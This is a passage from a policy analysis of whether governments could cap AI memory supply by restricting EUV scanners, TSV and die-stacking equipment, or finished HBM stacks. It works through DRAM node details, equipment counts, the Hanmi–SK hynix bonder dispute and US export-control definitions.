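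- Bitlines at 39 nm need one doubling, starting from 78 nm.
- Wordlines at 34 nm need two, starting from 136 nm.
- Active silicon at 24 nm needs two, starting from 96 nm.

Landing pads are harder to make because spacers produce lines and the pads are a grid of dots. A manufacturer can make dots by crossing two sets of lines, but that takes roughly twice the work. One EUV exposure can print the whole grid, which probably explains why SK hynix used EUV for landing pads early on.

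Each doubling adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and often another exposure to trim the ends of the lines. More steps mean more chances to ruin a die. Suppose that replacing one EUV layer adds ten steps, and that each step spoils 0.1% of the dies (these numbers are invented). One replaced layer then costs about 1% of output, and five replaced layers cost

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%.

The added steps also need etching and deposition machines, which take up cleanroom space. Patel considers that space the tightest limit on memory production in 2026 and 2027. The industry source in TrendForce's report thinks replacing a single EUV layer isn't difficult for now, but that the gap in difficulty widens beyond three layers.

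On the other hand, the evidence from finished chips doesn't show much of a penalty at the fifth generation. The density figures come from Choe's teardowns:

| | Samsung 1b | SK hynix 1b | Micron 1-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV layers | Probably five to seven | Four | None |
| Cell area (nm²) | 1,230 | 1,250 | 1,330 |
| Megabits per mm² of die | 447 | 431 | 435 |

Micron's cells are 6% to 8% larger, but it fits about as many bits on a square millimetre of die, so it must use less area for the surrounding circuits. The comparison is loose because Choe measured two phone memory dies and one DDR5 die. Density also doesn't measure cost, since a chip with the same density could have taken many more steps to make. Still, Samsung called 14 nm DRAM "not possible" with conventional DUV light in 2021, according to eeNews Europe's *Samsung starts mass production of 14nm EUV DDR5 DRAM*, but Choe measured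 a feature size of 13.1 nm in Micron's 1-beta.

Adopting EUV early can also hurt yields. Lee reports that Samsung struggled with yields after introducing EUV at 1z, with effects lasting until 1c, while SK hynix waited and improved both its yields and its margins. A Samsung official told Lee that some people inside the company now regret how it introduced EUV in DRAM.

Micron's *1 gamma technology brief* reports that the sixth generation, 1-gamma, yields over 30% more bits per wafer than 1-beta for the same type of DDR5 chip. If the report that 1-gamma uses EUV for only one layer is right, Micron got almost all of that gain with DUV. But according to TrendForce, Micron will expand its use of EUV at 1-delta, the node after 1-gamma. EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) reports that Micron aims to ramp up its next DRAM node in the second half of 2027.

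Samsung and SK hynix could not simply copy Micron's process if a cap took away their EUV scanners. They would have to develop new etching and deposition steps for four to seven layers, qualify the resulting chips with customers and find room for the machines. Patel points out that even an ordinary move from one node to the next requires a lot of retooling in a DRAM factory.

CXMT makes DRAM without EUV. Its newest node in Choe's slides, G4, has a feature size of 16 nm, about equal to the big three's 1z. A 16-gigabit DDR5 die is 67 mm² on G4 but 38 mm² on SK hynix's 1b, so CXMT needs about 76% more silicon for the same memory. The lack of EUV can't explain the whole gap, because Micron reached 1-beta without it. CXMT also has less experience, and since 2023 the export controls have covered some advanced DUV scanners too, according to *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026).

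### Which generations of HBM use EUV

Hsu lists the node behind each generation of HBM. Combining his list with the layer counts gives the EUV content of the DRAM dies in each stack:

| Generation | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1b, four layers | 1a, five | 1-beta, none |
| HBM4 | 1b, four | 1c, six or seven | 1-beta, none |
| HBM4E | 1c, five or six | 1c, six or seven | 1-gamma, one |

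Other reports match Hsu's list. TrendForce's *Micron Ships HBM4 Samples with 1ß Process to Multiple Customers* (2025) confirms that Micron's HBM4 uses 1-beta. TrendForce's *SK hynix 1c DRAM Reportedly to Overtake 1b as Main Process* (2026) reports that SK hynix is preparing HBM4E on 1c for mass production in 2027.

SK hynix's earlier HBM3 used no EUV either. Hsu puts it on the 1z node, and the company first used EUV in DRAM in 2021, on the later 1a node. Hsu's slides pair HBM3 with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which came before today's Blackwell and Rubin. SK hynix first used EUV in HBM with HBM3E.

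An EUV cap and an HBM cap would therefore affect different products:

| | DRAM dies made with EUV | DRAM dies made without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | HBM3E and HBM4 from SK hynix and Samsung | HBM3E and HBM4 from Micron; any HBM from CXMT |
| Commodity DRAM | 1a, 1b and 1c from SK hynix and Samsung; 1-gamma from Micron | 1-beta and older from Micron; everything from CXMT |

An EUV cap would limit the left-hand column, and an HBM cap would limit the top row. Only SK hynix and Samsung would fall under both caps.

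At Micron, an EUV cap would currently do almost the opposite of what its supporters want. All the company's EUV exposures go to its 1-gamma process, which makes commodity DRAM, while the memory dies in its HBM4 need none. Without EUV scanners, Micron would lose its densest DDR5 but could still make HBM4. The HBM4 base die shouldn't need EUV either, because Micron builds it on its own planar process, which uses an older style of transistor. The accelerator beside the stack does need EUV, so the cap would still slow AI chip production by limiting the supply of processors.

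The same pattern is milder at SK hynix, where an HBM4 wafer on 1b needs four EUV passes and a wafer of its newest DDR5 on 1c needs five or six. Samsung is the only maker whose HBM4 and newest commodity DRAM need the same number of passes.

The newest nodes are also taking over commodity production quickly. People in the industry told Chosun Biz that 1c made up about 13% of SK hynix's DRAM output in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16% at Samsung and 19% at Micron, TrendForce reports. They expected SK hynix to reach 34% and Samsung 31% by the fourth quarter. The figure for Micron doesn't fit the company's own forecast that 1-gamma would supply most of its bits by mid-2026. Even with 30% more bits per wafer, 19% of the wafers would supply only

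(0.19 × 1.3) ÷ (0.19 × 1.3 + 0.81) ≈ 23%

of the bits. Either the newspaper's sources underestimated Micron or the company's ramp was slower than it had planned. The answer matters for an EUV cap, since it decides how much of Micron's ordinary memory the cap could reach.

With HBM4E, all three makers will use EUV for their DRAM dies. Micron would still need only one layer, the case that the source in Chosun Biz thought easiest to replace. But Micron's HBM4E will also depend on EUV for its base die, which Micron will buy from TSMC. Dependence on EUV will grow in later generations. SK hynix plans to use 1c for HBM5 as well, according to TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis*, and Samsung plans to build HBM5E on 1d around 2030.

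CXMT must also make its HBM without EUV. Its G4 node is roughly equal to 1z, on which SK hynix and Samsung built HBM3, so its cells are dense enough for dies of that generation. CXMT must also cut the vias, stack the dies and get good yields, and EUV would not help with any of these. An EUV cap would therefore not change CXMT's HBM, but it would slow two of its three competitors.

### EUV in a gigawatt of AI chips

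Patel estimated in March 2026 how much lithography it takes to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which use HBM4. He counts 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3 nm wafers need

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes.

He puts the total at about 2 million but doesn't say how many passes he assumes per DRAM wafer. The other numbers give a good idea. If the 5 nm wafers also took 20 passes each, which is probably too many, they would add 0.12 million. That leaves about 0.78 million for DRAM:

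780,000 ÷ 170,000 ≈ 4.6 passes per wafer.

With no passes for the 5 nm wafers, the answer would be 5.3. Patel must be assuming about five layers, which is close to SK hynix's 1b and 1c.

To convert passes into machines, he assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.

Two million passes would then occupy 3.4 scanners for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. The scanners cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data centre.

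The result depends heavily on who makes the memory. The table shows the result for different layer counts, using 1.22 million passes for all the processor wafers.

| EUV layers per DRAM wafer | DRAM passes | Total passes | Scanners for a year | DRAM's share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Micron 1-beta) | 0 | 1.22 million | 2.1 | 0% |
| 4 (SK hynix 1b) | 0.68 million | 1.90 million | 3.2 | 36% |
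| 7 (Samsung 1c, high estimate) | 1.19 million | 2.41 million | 4.1 | 49% |

A gigawatt of accelerators with Samsung's memory needs about twice as many EUV scanners as a gigawatt with Micron's. Under an EUV cap, memory made without EUV would become more valuable, and accelerator companies would have a reason to buy as much of it as Micron could make.

EUV demand from processors is also uncertain. TrendForce reports that TSMC's standard 3 nm process uses up to 25 EUV layers and that TSMC exposes some of them twice. At 25 passes per wafer, the 3 nm wafers alone would need almost 1.4 million passes.

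The 170,000 DRAM wafers probably include more than HBM. About 1,750 of SK hynix's 38 mm² DDR5 dies fit on a wafer, which gives 3,500 gigabytes before any losses. HBM takes about three times the wafer area per gigabyte, so a wafer of it yields roughly 1,200 gigabytes. If all 170,000 wafers were HBM, they would hold

170,000 × 1,200 ≈ 200 million gigabytes.

A Rubin chip carries eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM4, or 288 gigabytes in total, so the wafers would supply about 700,000 chips. Sharing a gigawatt among them gives about 1.4 kilowatts each, which has to cover the chip, its share of the server processors and network, and the cooling. That looks too low, so Patel has probably counted the servers' LPDDR and DDR5 as well. *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026) describes LPDDR as finding a new role in data centres alongside HBM. If so, a limit on HBM would not reach all the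 DRAM that goes into an AI data centre.

By the same figures, four EUV passes on SK hynix's 1b produce 3,500 gigabytes of DDR5, or about 875 gigabytes per pass, compared with only 300 gigabytes per pass for HBM. One pass makes about enough HBM for one Rubin chip, or enough DDR5 for 55 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Scanners may also be slower than Patel assumes. Chen infers from the size of SK hynix's March 2026 order that they expose fewer than 50 wafers an hour in practice. At 50 an hour and 80% uptime, a scanner makes about 350,000 passes a year, and Patel's gigawatt would need 5.7 scanners. Chen's estimate assumes that SK hynix bought half the machines for one expansion of 100,000 wafers a month. If it ordered some of them for later lines, the machines are faster than he thinks. A ceiling on exposures would avoid this uncertainty, but anyone setting a ceiling on installed scanners would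 need to know how fast they run.

### Cells that need fewer passes per bit

EUV use per bit depends on both the number of EUV passes per wafer and the number of bits per wafer. A new cell design can lower the number of passes per bit by putting more bits on each wafer, even if the number of EUV layers stays the same.

Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature on the chip. Today's cell is nominally 3F by 2F, or 6F², though actual cells are somewhat larger. A 4F² cell is 2F by 2F. It takes up a third less area because its transistor stands upright under the capacitor instead of lying partly sideways.

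The gain for the whole chip is smaller. SK hynix's 16-gigabit 1b die has about 17.2 billion cells of 1,250 nm² each, which cover 21.5 mm², or 57% of the die. Shrinking them by a third would save 7.2 mm² and leave a die of 30.8 mm². A wafer would then hold

38.0 ÷ 30.8 ≈ 1.23 times as many bits,

if the circuits around the cells stayed the same. With five EUV layers before and after, passes per bit would fall by about 19%. But the wires would also have to run closer together. At the same F, bitlines would go from 3F apart to 2F, which might take additional exposures and use up some of the saving.

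Manufacturers disagree about whether the 4F² cell is worth adopting. Micron gave up on it in October 2026 after two decades of research, saying that it offered no meaningful gain in density and made manufacturing more complex and expensive (Tom's Hardware, *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*). *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Micron's main objection is the capacitor, which has to hold enough charge for the chip to read but has less room in a smaller cell. SK hynix plans to extend the 6F² cell with more EUV and keeps 4F² on its roadmap for later (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix bets on EUV to extend 6F-squared DRAM*). Samsung and SK hynix both want to go below 10 nm in 2028, with different cell structures (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix diverge on cell design for sub-10nm DRAM in 2028*).

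CXMT is moving 4F² towards production, and it has the most to gain. Its G4 cell covers about 2,000 nm². At the same feature size, a 4F² cell would be a third smaller, about 1,330 nm², which matches Micron's 1-beta. It would need more multi-patterning, because at F = 16 nm the lines of a 4F² cell are 32 nm apart and take two spacer doublings, while G4's bitlines at 48 nm and wordlines at 42 nm need only one. If CXMT can make the capacitors work, it could catch up by about two generations without EUV, and an EUV cap would have even less effect on the world's supply of DRAM.

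Micron, by contrast, plans to introduce wafer bonding at its 1-epsilon node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*. Flash memory makers already build the cells on one wafer and the surrounding circuits on another, then bond the two. If Micron did the same for a die like SK hynix's, where cells cover 57% of the area, the cell wafer could hold up to 1.75 times as many bits as a conventional wafer. The circuit wafer might not need EUV, because its features are larger.

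High-NA EUV scanners, ASML's next generation of machines, gather a wider cone of light to print finer patterns. Samsung and SK hynix both aim to use them for DRAM production in 2028, and Samsung expects to replace some repeated exposures with a single one. Fewer exposures would then count toward a cap, although each would do more of the patterning.

3D DRAM would make the largest difference. It stacks many layers of cells on the same wafer, as flash memory already does, and a single exposure can define a pattern that is then etched through all of them. If each cell took up ten times as much area as today's but a chip had 60 layers of them, a wafer would hold six times as many bits for about the same number of passes. Patel expects the industry to adopt 3D DRAM at the end of this decade or early in the next. Manufacturers still plan to use EUV because they need to line up the layers very accurately,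 but he thinks lithography's share of the cost of a DRAM wafer would fall sharply after climbing above 20%.

An exposure ceiling based on today's wafers would then allow several times as much memory, both HBM and DDR5. To limit DRAM to the same number of bits, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling with each new cell design.

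## Could a cap be set on TSV and stacking equipment?

Nearly all ordinary memory has no through-silicon vias (TSVs) or stacked dies. A limit on the machines that make TSVs and stack dies would restrict HBM production, and a manufacturer that reached the limit could use its other wafers for DDR5. The limit would last only if memory makers could not easily get the same machines elsewhere.

### HBM capacity in TSV wafers

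The industry states HBM capacity in TSV wafers a month, the number of wafers the via tools can handle, because those tools limit how much HBM a DRAM factory can make. The unit also stays the same when a factory moves from 8-high to 12-high stacks, even though the factory then makes fewer stacks from the same wafers.

The figures below come from market researchers and from Korean newspapers quoting industry sources.

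| Maker | Forecast for 2024 | Latest estimate (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 130,000 | 150,000 to 200,000 |
| SK hynix | 120,000 to 125,000 | 150,000 to 200,000 |
| Micron | 20,000 | About 100,000 by the end of 2026 |

TrendForce made the 2024 forecasts, which appear in Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. The newer forecasts are in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M* (2026). Samsung is probably near the bottom of its range, because Chosun Daily reported that the company was processing around 150,000 wafers a month for HBM, half of them for HBM4.

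Micron's low figure in 2024 reflected its lack of experience with vias. Its capacity reached 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) reports a plan to add up to 60,000 by the end of 2026. The increase may arrive late, because TrendForce puts the two Korean companies at three to four times Micron's current level, which implies that Micron was still at about 50,000 in September. To meet the plan, it would have to double its capacity in four months.

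At the low end of the estimates, the three companies will be able to process a combined 400,000 TSV wafers a month once Micron reaches 100,000. If governments capped the total at 300,000 and divided it in proportion to capacity, Samsung and SK hynix would get 112,500 each and Micron 75,000. Each company would make DDR5 on the wafers it could no longer send to the TSV tools.

The ceiling would leak slowly, because manufacturers keep getting more memory out of each wafer. TrendForce cites a report that Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from around 60% to nearly 80% in six months. If so, the same quota would produce a third more HBM4. Shorter stacks would help a little too, since the top die needs no vias. The memory gained per die with vias is

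12 ÷ 11 = 1.09 dies' worth for 12-high, and 8 ÷ 7 = 1.14 for 8-high.

Switching to 8-high stacks would let manufacturers make about 5% more HBM under the same quota. According to TrendForce, Samsung and SK hynix already plan to ship more 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia to manage heat and secure supply.

A regulator would also have to decide whether base dies count, since they have vias too and TSMC makes SK hynix's base dies. Checking the total would be fairly easy, because an inspector could count wafers at the etcher that cuts the vias and again at the etcher that exposes them. The two counts should differ only by the wafers lost in between.

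### Via etchers, deposition and plating tools

The American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials lead the market for machines that cut vias and fill them with copper. CXMT relies on both, and on Japan's Tokyo Electron, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory: The Critical Gaps in US Export Controls* (2026), an online commentary from AI Frontiers.

The industry doesn't need many via etchers. The US export rule for chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), describes an advanced one as cutting more than 7 µm a minute. At that speed, a 50 µm hole takes about 7.1 minutes. For 400,000 wafers a month, that is

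400,000 × 7.1 minutes ≈ 47,000 hours of etching.

A chamber that runs 80% of the time works 584 hours a month, so the whole industry would need about 80 chambers. Etching machines usually group several chambers around one robot. With four chambers per machine, the industry would need about 20 machines, or 40 if loading and cleaning double the time per wafer. Newer etchers may be faster, which would lower the number.

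The market for TSV and stacking equipment is small compared with the lithography market. Applied Materials expected its HBM packaging revenue to grow as much as sixfold in fiscal 2024, to more than $600 million, or about the price of three EUV scanners at $200 million each.

Chipmakers also use TSV and stacking equipment to make some image sensors, the silicon interposers under AI processors and the stacked DDR5 dies in high-capacity server modules. A cap on sales would need exemptions for the sensors and server modules, and an exempt etcher could cut HBM vias just as well. Some tools are more specialised. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* describes the Opta Quad polisher, which handles the thicker films and longer polishing times of packaging work, but customers can also use it for packaging unrelated to HBM.

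A cap on American and Japanese sales would also leave out China's own toolmakers. One of them, AMEC, already sells a via etcher.

### Grinders and temporary bonders

Grinders are the worst equipment to cap. Chipmakers thin almost every wafer before packaging, so a shortage of grinders would affect phone processors, flash memory and the commodity DRAM that the cap should spare. A cap would, however, involve few companies and one government, because the Japanese company Disco dominates the market, ahead of Tokyo Seimitsu, which is also Japanese.

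Temporary bonders, which attach the carrier wafer, come mainly from EV Group in Austria, SÜSS MicroTec in Germany and Tokyo Electron. At an assumed 20 wafers an hour per machine, 400,000 wafers a month would take about 35 machines. Makers of image sensors, power chips and interposers also need these bonders.

The etcher that exposes the vias from the back is more specific to stacked chips than the grinder used before it. The Bureau of Industry and Security singles out machines that stop at a precise depth and correct for uneven grinding. That makes the etcher a better target and a useful second place to count wafers.

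### TC bonders and the Hanmi dispute

The Korean company Hanmi bet early on TC bonders for HBM, while the two leading makers of bonding equipment, Besi of the Netherlands and ASMPT of Singapore, ignored them. According to Patel and colleagues, this gave Hanmi a near monopoly.

A rough count of the bonders needed starts with the dies. About 440 HBM4 dies fit on a wafer, and if 300 of them work, 400,000 wafers yield 120 million dies a month to stack. Suppose a bonder places one die every six seconds and runs 80% of the time:

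600 per hour × 584 hours ≈ 350,000 dies a month, so 120 million ÷ 350,000 ≈ 340 machines.

The six seconds are an assumption. SK hynix's machines should work faster than those at Samsung and Micron, because its process uses them only to fix each die in place. Even so, the number of machines is far higher than for via etchers, and they are cheap. Hanmi's entire 2025 revenue was 576.7 billion won (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*), or about $400 million, the price of two EUV scanners.

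Until the autumn of 2024, SK hynix, the world's leading HBM maker, bought all its TC bonders from Hanmi, a small company. It then placed a large order with Hanmi's Korean rival Hanwha Semitech, reportedly at a higher price, although Hanwha's machines had not yet qualified for the HBM that SK hynix sells to Nvidia. In April 2025 Hanmi responded by withdrawing its service engineers from SK hynix's factories, which put SK hynix under severe pressure.

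Patel and colleagues estimate that without service SK hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. Samsung and Micron could not have filled the gap quickly. Hanwha had not yet delivered its machines, and a batch from ASMPT, also ordered the previous autumn, did not work for 12-high HBM3E. SK hynix placed a small new order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

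SK hynix gave in before anyone found out how long the lines would have lasted. But after about six months its alternatives had failed or not arrived, which is good evidence that a replacement can take longer than that, even when another company sells the same type of machine. The dispute was also about maintenance. A ban on new bonders would only stop HBM capacity from growing, but a ban that also covered service and spare parts could shrink it.

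Hanmi's hold has since weakened. *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026) reports that Hanwha Semitech returned to profit in the second quarter of 2026 because of its TC bonders. That was less than two years after its first large order. Besi and ASMPT are also improving their HBM bonders, and Samsung can buy from its own equipment subsidiary, SEMES.

Patents could slow the newcomers. Wang (2026) reports in *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents* that Hanmi and Hanwha met in a Seoul court in July 2026 over patents on TC bonders. A Korean ruling might help Hanmi against Hanwha, but it would do little against a Chinese company that copied the machines for use in China.

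Supply is tight enough for now that a cap on deliveries would probably bind quickly. Hanmi is expanding its output and warns that demand could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*). Hanmi benefits from this warning because it encourages customers to order early.

Bonder makers also sell to companies that package processors. 이 reports that a Taiwanese foundry has started using Hanmi's machines on a production line for AI chips, the first Korean equipment of this kind to qualify there. In October 2026, Hanmi showed five systems for such packaging, alongside its latest HBM bonder and a wider model due in 2027 (Chiang (2026), in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). This overlap weakens a cap less than the overlap in grinders does, because much of the other work is also for AI, but it would be harder to tell from a sales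 record which bonders were for memory.

A limit on TC bonders might also push SK hynix back to shorter stacks, which its earlier process joined without them. If that process still works for HBM4, SK hynix could keep making 8-high stacks no matter how few bonders it had.

### Hybrid bonders

According to Tom's Hardware, Besi and Applied Materials sell a joint hybrid-bonding system, ASMPT works with EV Group, and SK hynix is developing bonders with Hanwha. Besi is ahead, and analysts expected its hybrid-bonding revenue to grow from about €36 million in 2023 to roughly €476 million in 2026.

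The machines that place single dies run at 1,600 to 2,000 placements an hour. At those rated speeds, stacking 120 million dies a month would take

120 million ÷ (2,000 × 584) ≈ 100 machines, or about 130 at the lower speed.

Actual speeds in a 12-high or 16-high stack would be lower. Samsung is preparing a line of about 50 hybrid bonders at Pyeongtaek for HBM and logic chips, and is considering Korean suppliers because its price talks with Besi have dragged on (Wang 2026, *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*). In theory, 50 machines could stack all the dies from Samsung's 150,000 TSV wafers a month. Samsung can already threaten to switch suppliers before the technology has reached HBM production, which suggests the technology would be hard to control through one company.

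Hybrid bonders already have a large market in processors. AMD uses them to stack extra memory on its chips and to build its MI300 accelerators, and Intel uses them for a server processor. A cap would have to exempt these uses or slow the production of server processors as well.

Makers of flash memory and image sensors also use hybrid bonding, but they join two whole wafers and cut them up afterwards. HBM makers want to place individual dies so that they can test each one first. A cap could cover only the machines that place individual dies, which would exempt flash, image sensors and the wafer bonding that Micron plans for ordinary DRAM.

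HBM makers could then try bonding whole wafers too. They could no longer leave out bad dies, so if 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, just 28% of 12-high stacks would contain only working dies. Getting around the cap this way would waste a lot of silicon, but a manufacturer might accept the loss if HBM prices were high enough.

A rule based on TC bonders might last only one or two generations of HBM. SK hynix is already preparing for hybrid bonding, though it no longer expects to need it before HBM5 (Yu 2026, *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race*). A limit on TSV wafers would still work after that change, because the stacks need vias with either bonding method.

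### What US rules already restrict

Since December 2024, the United States has required a licence to send some of this equipment to China, Macau and other restricted countries. The rule does not limit how many machines Samsung, SK hynix or Micron may buy for their factories elsewhere.

The rule covers two kinds of etcher for stacked chips. The first cuts vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, with less than 2% variation and at more than 7 µm a minute. The second exposes the vias from the back. The agency tried to exclude the via tools that makers of older chips use, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS.

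Any limit on etchers that relied on a technical threshold would need regular revision, because via dimensions change. A typical HBM via is 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, a depth-to-width ratio of exactly ten to one. The dies in a 16-high stack are only 20 to 25 µm thick, so vias of the same width would need a ratio of about five to one, which a machine outside the definition could cut. Manufacturers may also narrow the vias, which would raise the ratio again.

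The rule applies to a listed machine made abroad if the machine contains a chip made with American equipment, and the agency presumes that every chip meets this test. CSIS says this could conceivably cover all the chipmaking equipment in the world. Companies in 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, are exempt when they export from home, on the understanding that their own governments apply similar controls. South Korea and Singapore are not among the 33. If the United States added bonders to its list of controlled equipment, it could therefore claim authority over Korean machines more easily than over Dutch or Japanese ones. South Korea has since tightened its own HBM controls, according to Patel and colleagues.

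AI Frontiers points out that the controls don't cover hybrid bonding, and recommends adding it, along with the tools that check how well two dies line up. The agency did close one similar gap. An earlier rule on supplying toolmakers distinguished machines for making wafers from machines for packaging chips. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the agency dropped the distinction because it feared that buyers would divert packaging equipment to wafer production. Under a cap on bonders, buyers could do the reverse and declare HBM equipment as general packaging equipment.

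Washington has also loosened or held back controls since then. It never put CXMT on the Entity List, a step that would have required licences for nearly all American sales to the company. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the list to listed companies' subsidiaries.

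### What CXMT's stockpile shows about acting late

The December 2024 controls came after nine months of signals that they were coming, and exporters of the listed equipment had until the end of the month to comply. Chinese companies used the time to buy both finished HBM and the machines for making it. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably acquired enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The controls would start to limit its output and its move to newer generations only after that.

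Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of 2025, which would mean 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Its output seems to be much lower. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese makers can produce about 7 million units of mostly HBM3 in 2026. The commentary uses the word "dies" for these units, but its figure of 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each only makes sense if they are stacks.

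Seven million 8-high stacks contain 56 million DRAM dies. If a wafer holds about 640 HBM3 dies and half of them work, those stacks would take

56 million ÷ 320 = 175,000 wafers a year, or about 15,000 a month.

That is around a third of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast. CXMT may have bought fewer machines than they thought, or its yields may be well below half. If low yields are the reason, the stockpile has given CXMT time to learn to use the machines well, and the controls will matter less once it has.

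A worldwide cap would give the three big makers the same incentive to buy early, and they could afford to buy far more. A year of Hanmi's output costs $400 million, about a tenth of the $3.87 billion that SK hynix is spending on one packaging plant in Indiana. Stockpiling EUV scanners would be much harder, because each one costs so much and ASML can't build many at short notice. If governments debated a cap on bonders for a year, the industry could probably finish buying before the cap took effect.

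### How the machines compare with EUV scanners

At the low end of the capacity estimates, SK hynix can process 150,000 TSV wafers a month, each of which takes four EUV passes. Samsung's wafers take five passes for HBM3E and six or seven for HBM4, and Micron's take none. The total is about 17.5 million passes a year, which would occupy 30 scanners at Patel's assumed speed or 50 at Chen's. The table compares this with the estimates for the other machines.

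| | EUV scanners | Via etchers | TC bonders | Hybrid bonders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main makers | ASML | Lam Research, Applied Materials, AMEC | Hanmi, Hanwha, ASMPT, Besi, SEMES | Besi with Applied Materials, ASMPT, Hanwha |
| Machines for 400,000 HBM wafers a month | 30 to 50 | 20 to 40 | About 340 | 100 to 130 at rated speed |
| Time for a newcomer | 17 years for ASML | Rivals already sell them | Under two years | About five years |
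| Other main uses | Processors, DDR5, LPDDR | Interposers, image sensors, stacked DDR5 | Processor packaging | Processors |

The time for hybrid bonders runs from 2020, when Besi and Applied Materials began their partnership, to their joint system in late 2025. All the times depend on the starting point, since Hanwha already made other packaging machines and ASML already made scanners.

A regulator could follow every EUV scanner from one factory in the Netherlands, but would have to trace hundreds of TC bonders from at least three countries, and their owners could resell them. A scanner also weighs more than 150 tonnes and can't be installed without ASML's help, while a TC bonder is closer in size to a large cabinet.

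Via etchers would be a weaker control point than EUV scanners, even though they are about as few in number as the scanners that HBM needs. Only ASML can make the scanners, but there are few etchers only because the industry doesn't need more. If an HBM maker wanted twice as many, Lam Research or Applied Materials could supply them, and both already export widely.

### Where an equipment cap would hold best

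The main argument for a cap on TSV and stacking equipment is that it would barely affect ordinary DRAM. An EUV cap would restrict Micron's newest DDR5 but not its HBM4. A TSV cap would restrict HBM at all three companies, on any process node and with or without EUV, and would leave DDR5 unaffected except for some high-capacity server modules.

Restricting machine sales would be a weak way to enforce a cap. Several companies in several countries make each tool, other industries have good reasons to buy them, and memory makers already own enough for about 350,000 wafers a month, even at the low end of the estimates. A sales ban would freeze capacity at that level, but yields would keep rising. The Hanmi dispute suggests that withdrawing service would have a much stronger effect, but SK hynix had no working alternative at the time, and each new supplier makes a repeat less likely.

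A quota on TSV wafers at the factories looks more promising. Only three companies outside China are significant HBM makers, and Freed and colleagues describe HBM manufacturing as concentrated in a handful of East Asian facilities. Stacking is starting to spread, as Micron has a plant due in Singapore around 2027 and SK hynix has one due in Indiana in 2028. But the vias will likely still be made on the DRAM lines, because each wafer has to return there for its upper layers of wiring. Counting wafers at the TSV step would therefore cover fewer sites than counting bonders, and it would still work if the industry moved to hybrid bonding.

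The quota would need inspectors inside the factories and a definition of which TSV wafers count. It would also need South Korea's consent, since two of the three companies and the leading bonder maker are Korean, whereas the Netherlands could restrict EUV scanners by itself. CXMT would stay outside the quota unless China joined, but at perhaps 15,000 wafers a month of older HBM, it could replace only a small part of the supply that a quota on the others removed.

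## Could a cap count finished HBM stacks?

A finished HBM stack is easier to recognise than the wafers it came from, and the United States already has a legal definition of one. It uses that definition to restrict exports to China and does not limit how many stacks the industry makes. A cap on output could use the same definition, but governments would also need to check that manufacturers had declared every stack.

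### How US law separates HBM from other DRAM

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export controls, defines HBM by how much data it moves for its size:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ square millimetres of stack.

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts DRAM as HBM if its memory bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard. When BIS wrote the rule in December 2024, every HBM stack in production exceeded that threshold. BIS chose bandwidth density over total bandwidth because a buyer could otherwise have stayed under the limit by using more, smaller stacks.

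Exporters need a licence to ship these stacks to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the agency presumes that it will refuse Chinese buyers. Once a stack is in a package with a processor, the controls on AI chips apply instead of the HBM entry. An exception lets US and allied companies send stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre to packaging sites in China under strict conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, last updated in February 2025, keeps that figure.

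A separate definition decides which Chinese factories count as making advanced DRAM, which brings tighter limits on the equipment they can buy. The agency has changed it twice:

| Test | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | Dropped | – |
| Cell area | – | Under 0.0019 µm² | Under 0.0026 µm² |
| Gigabits per mm² | – | Over 0.288 | Over 0.20 |
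| Vias per die | – | – | Over 3,000 |

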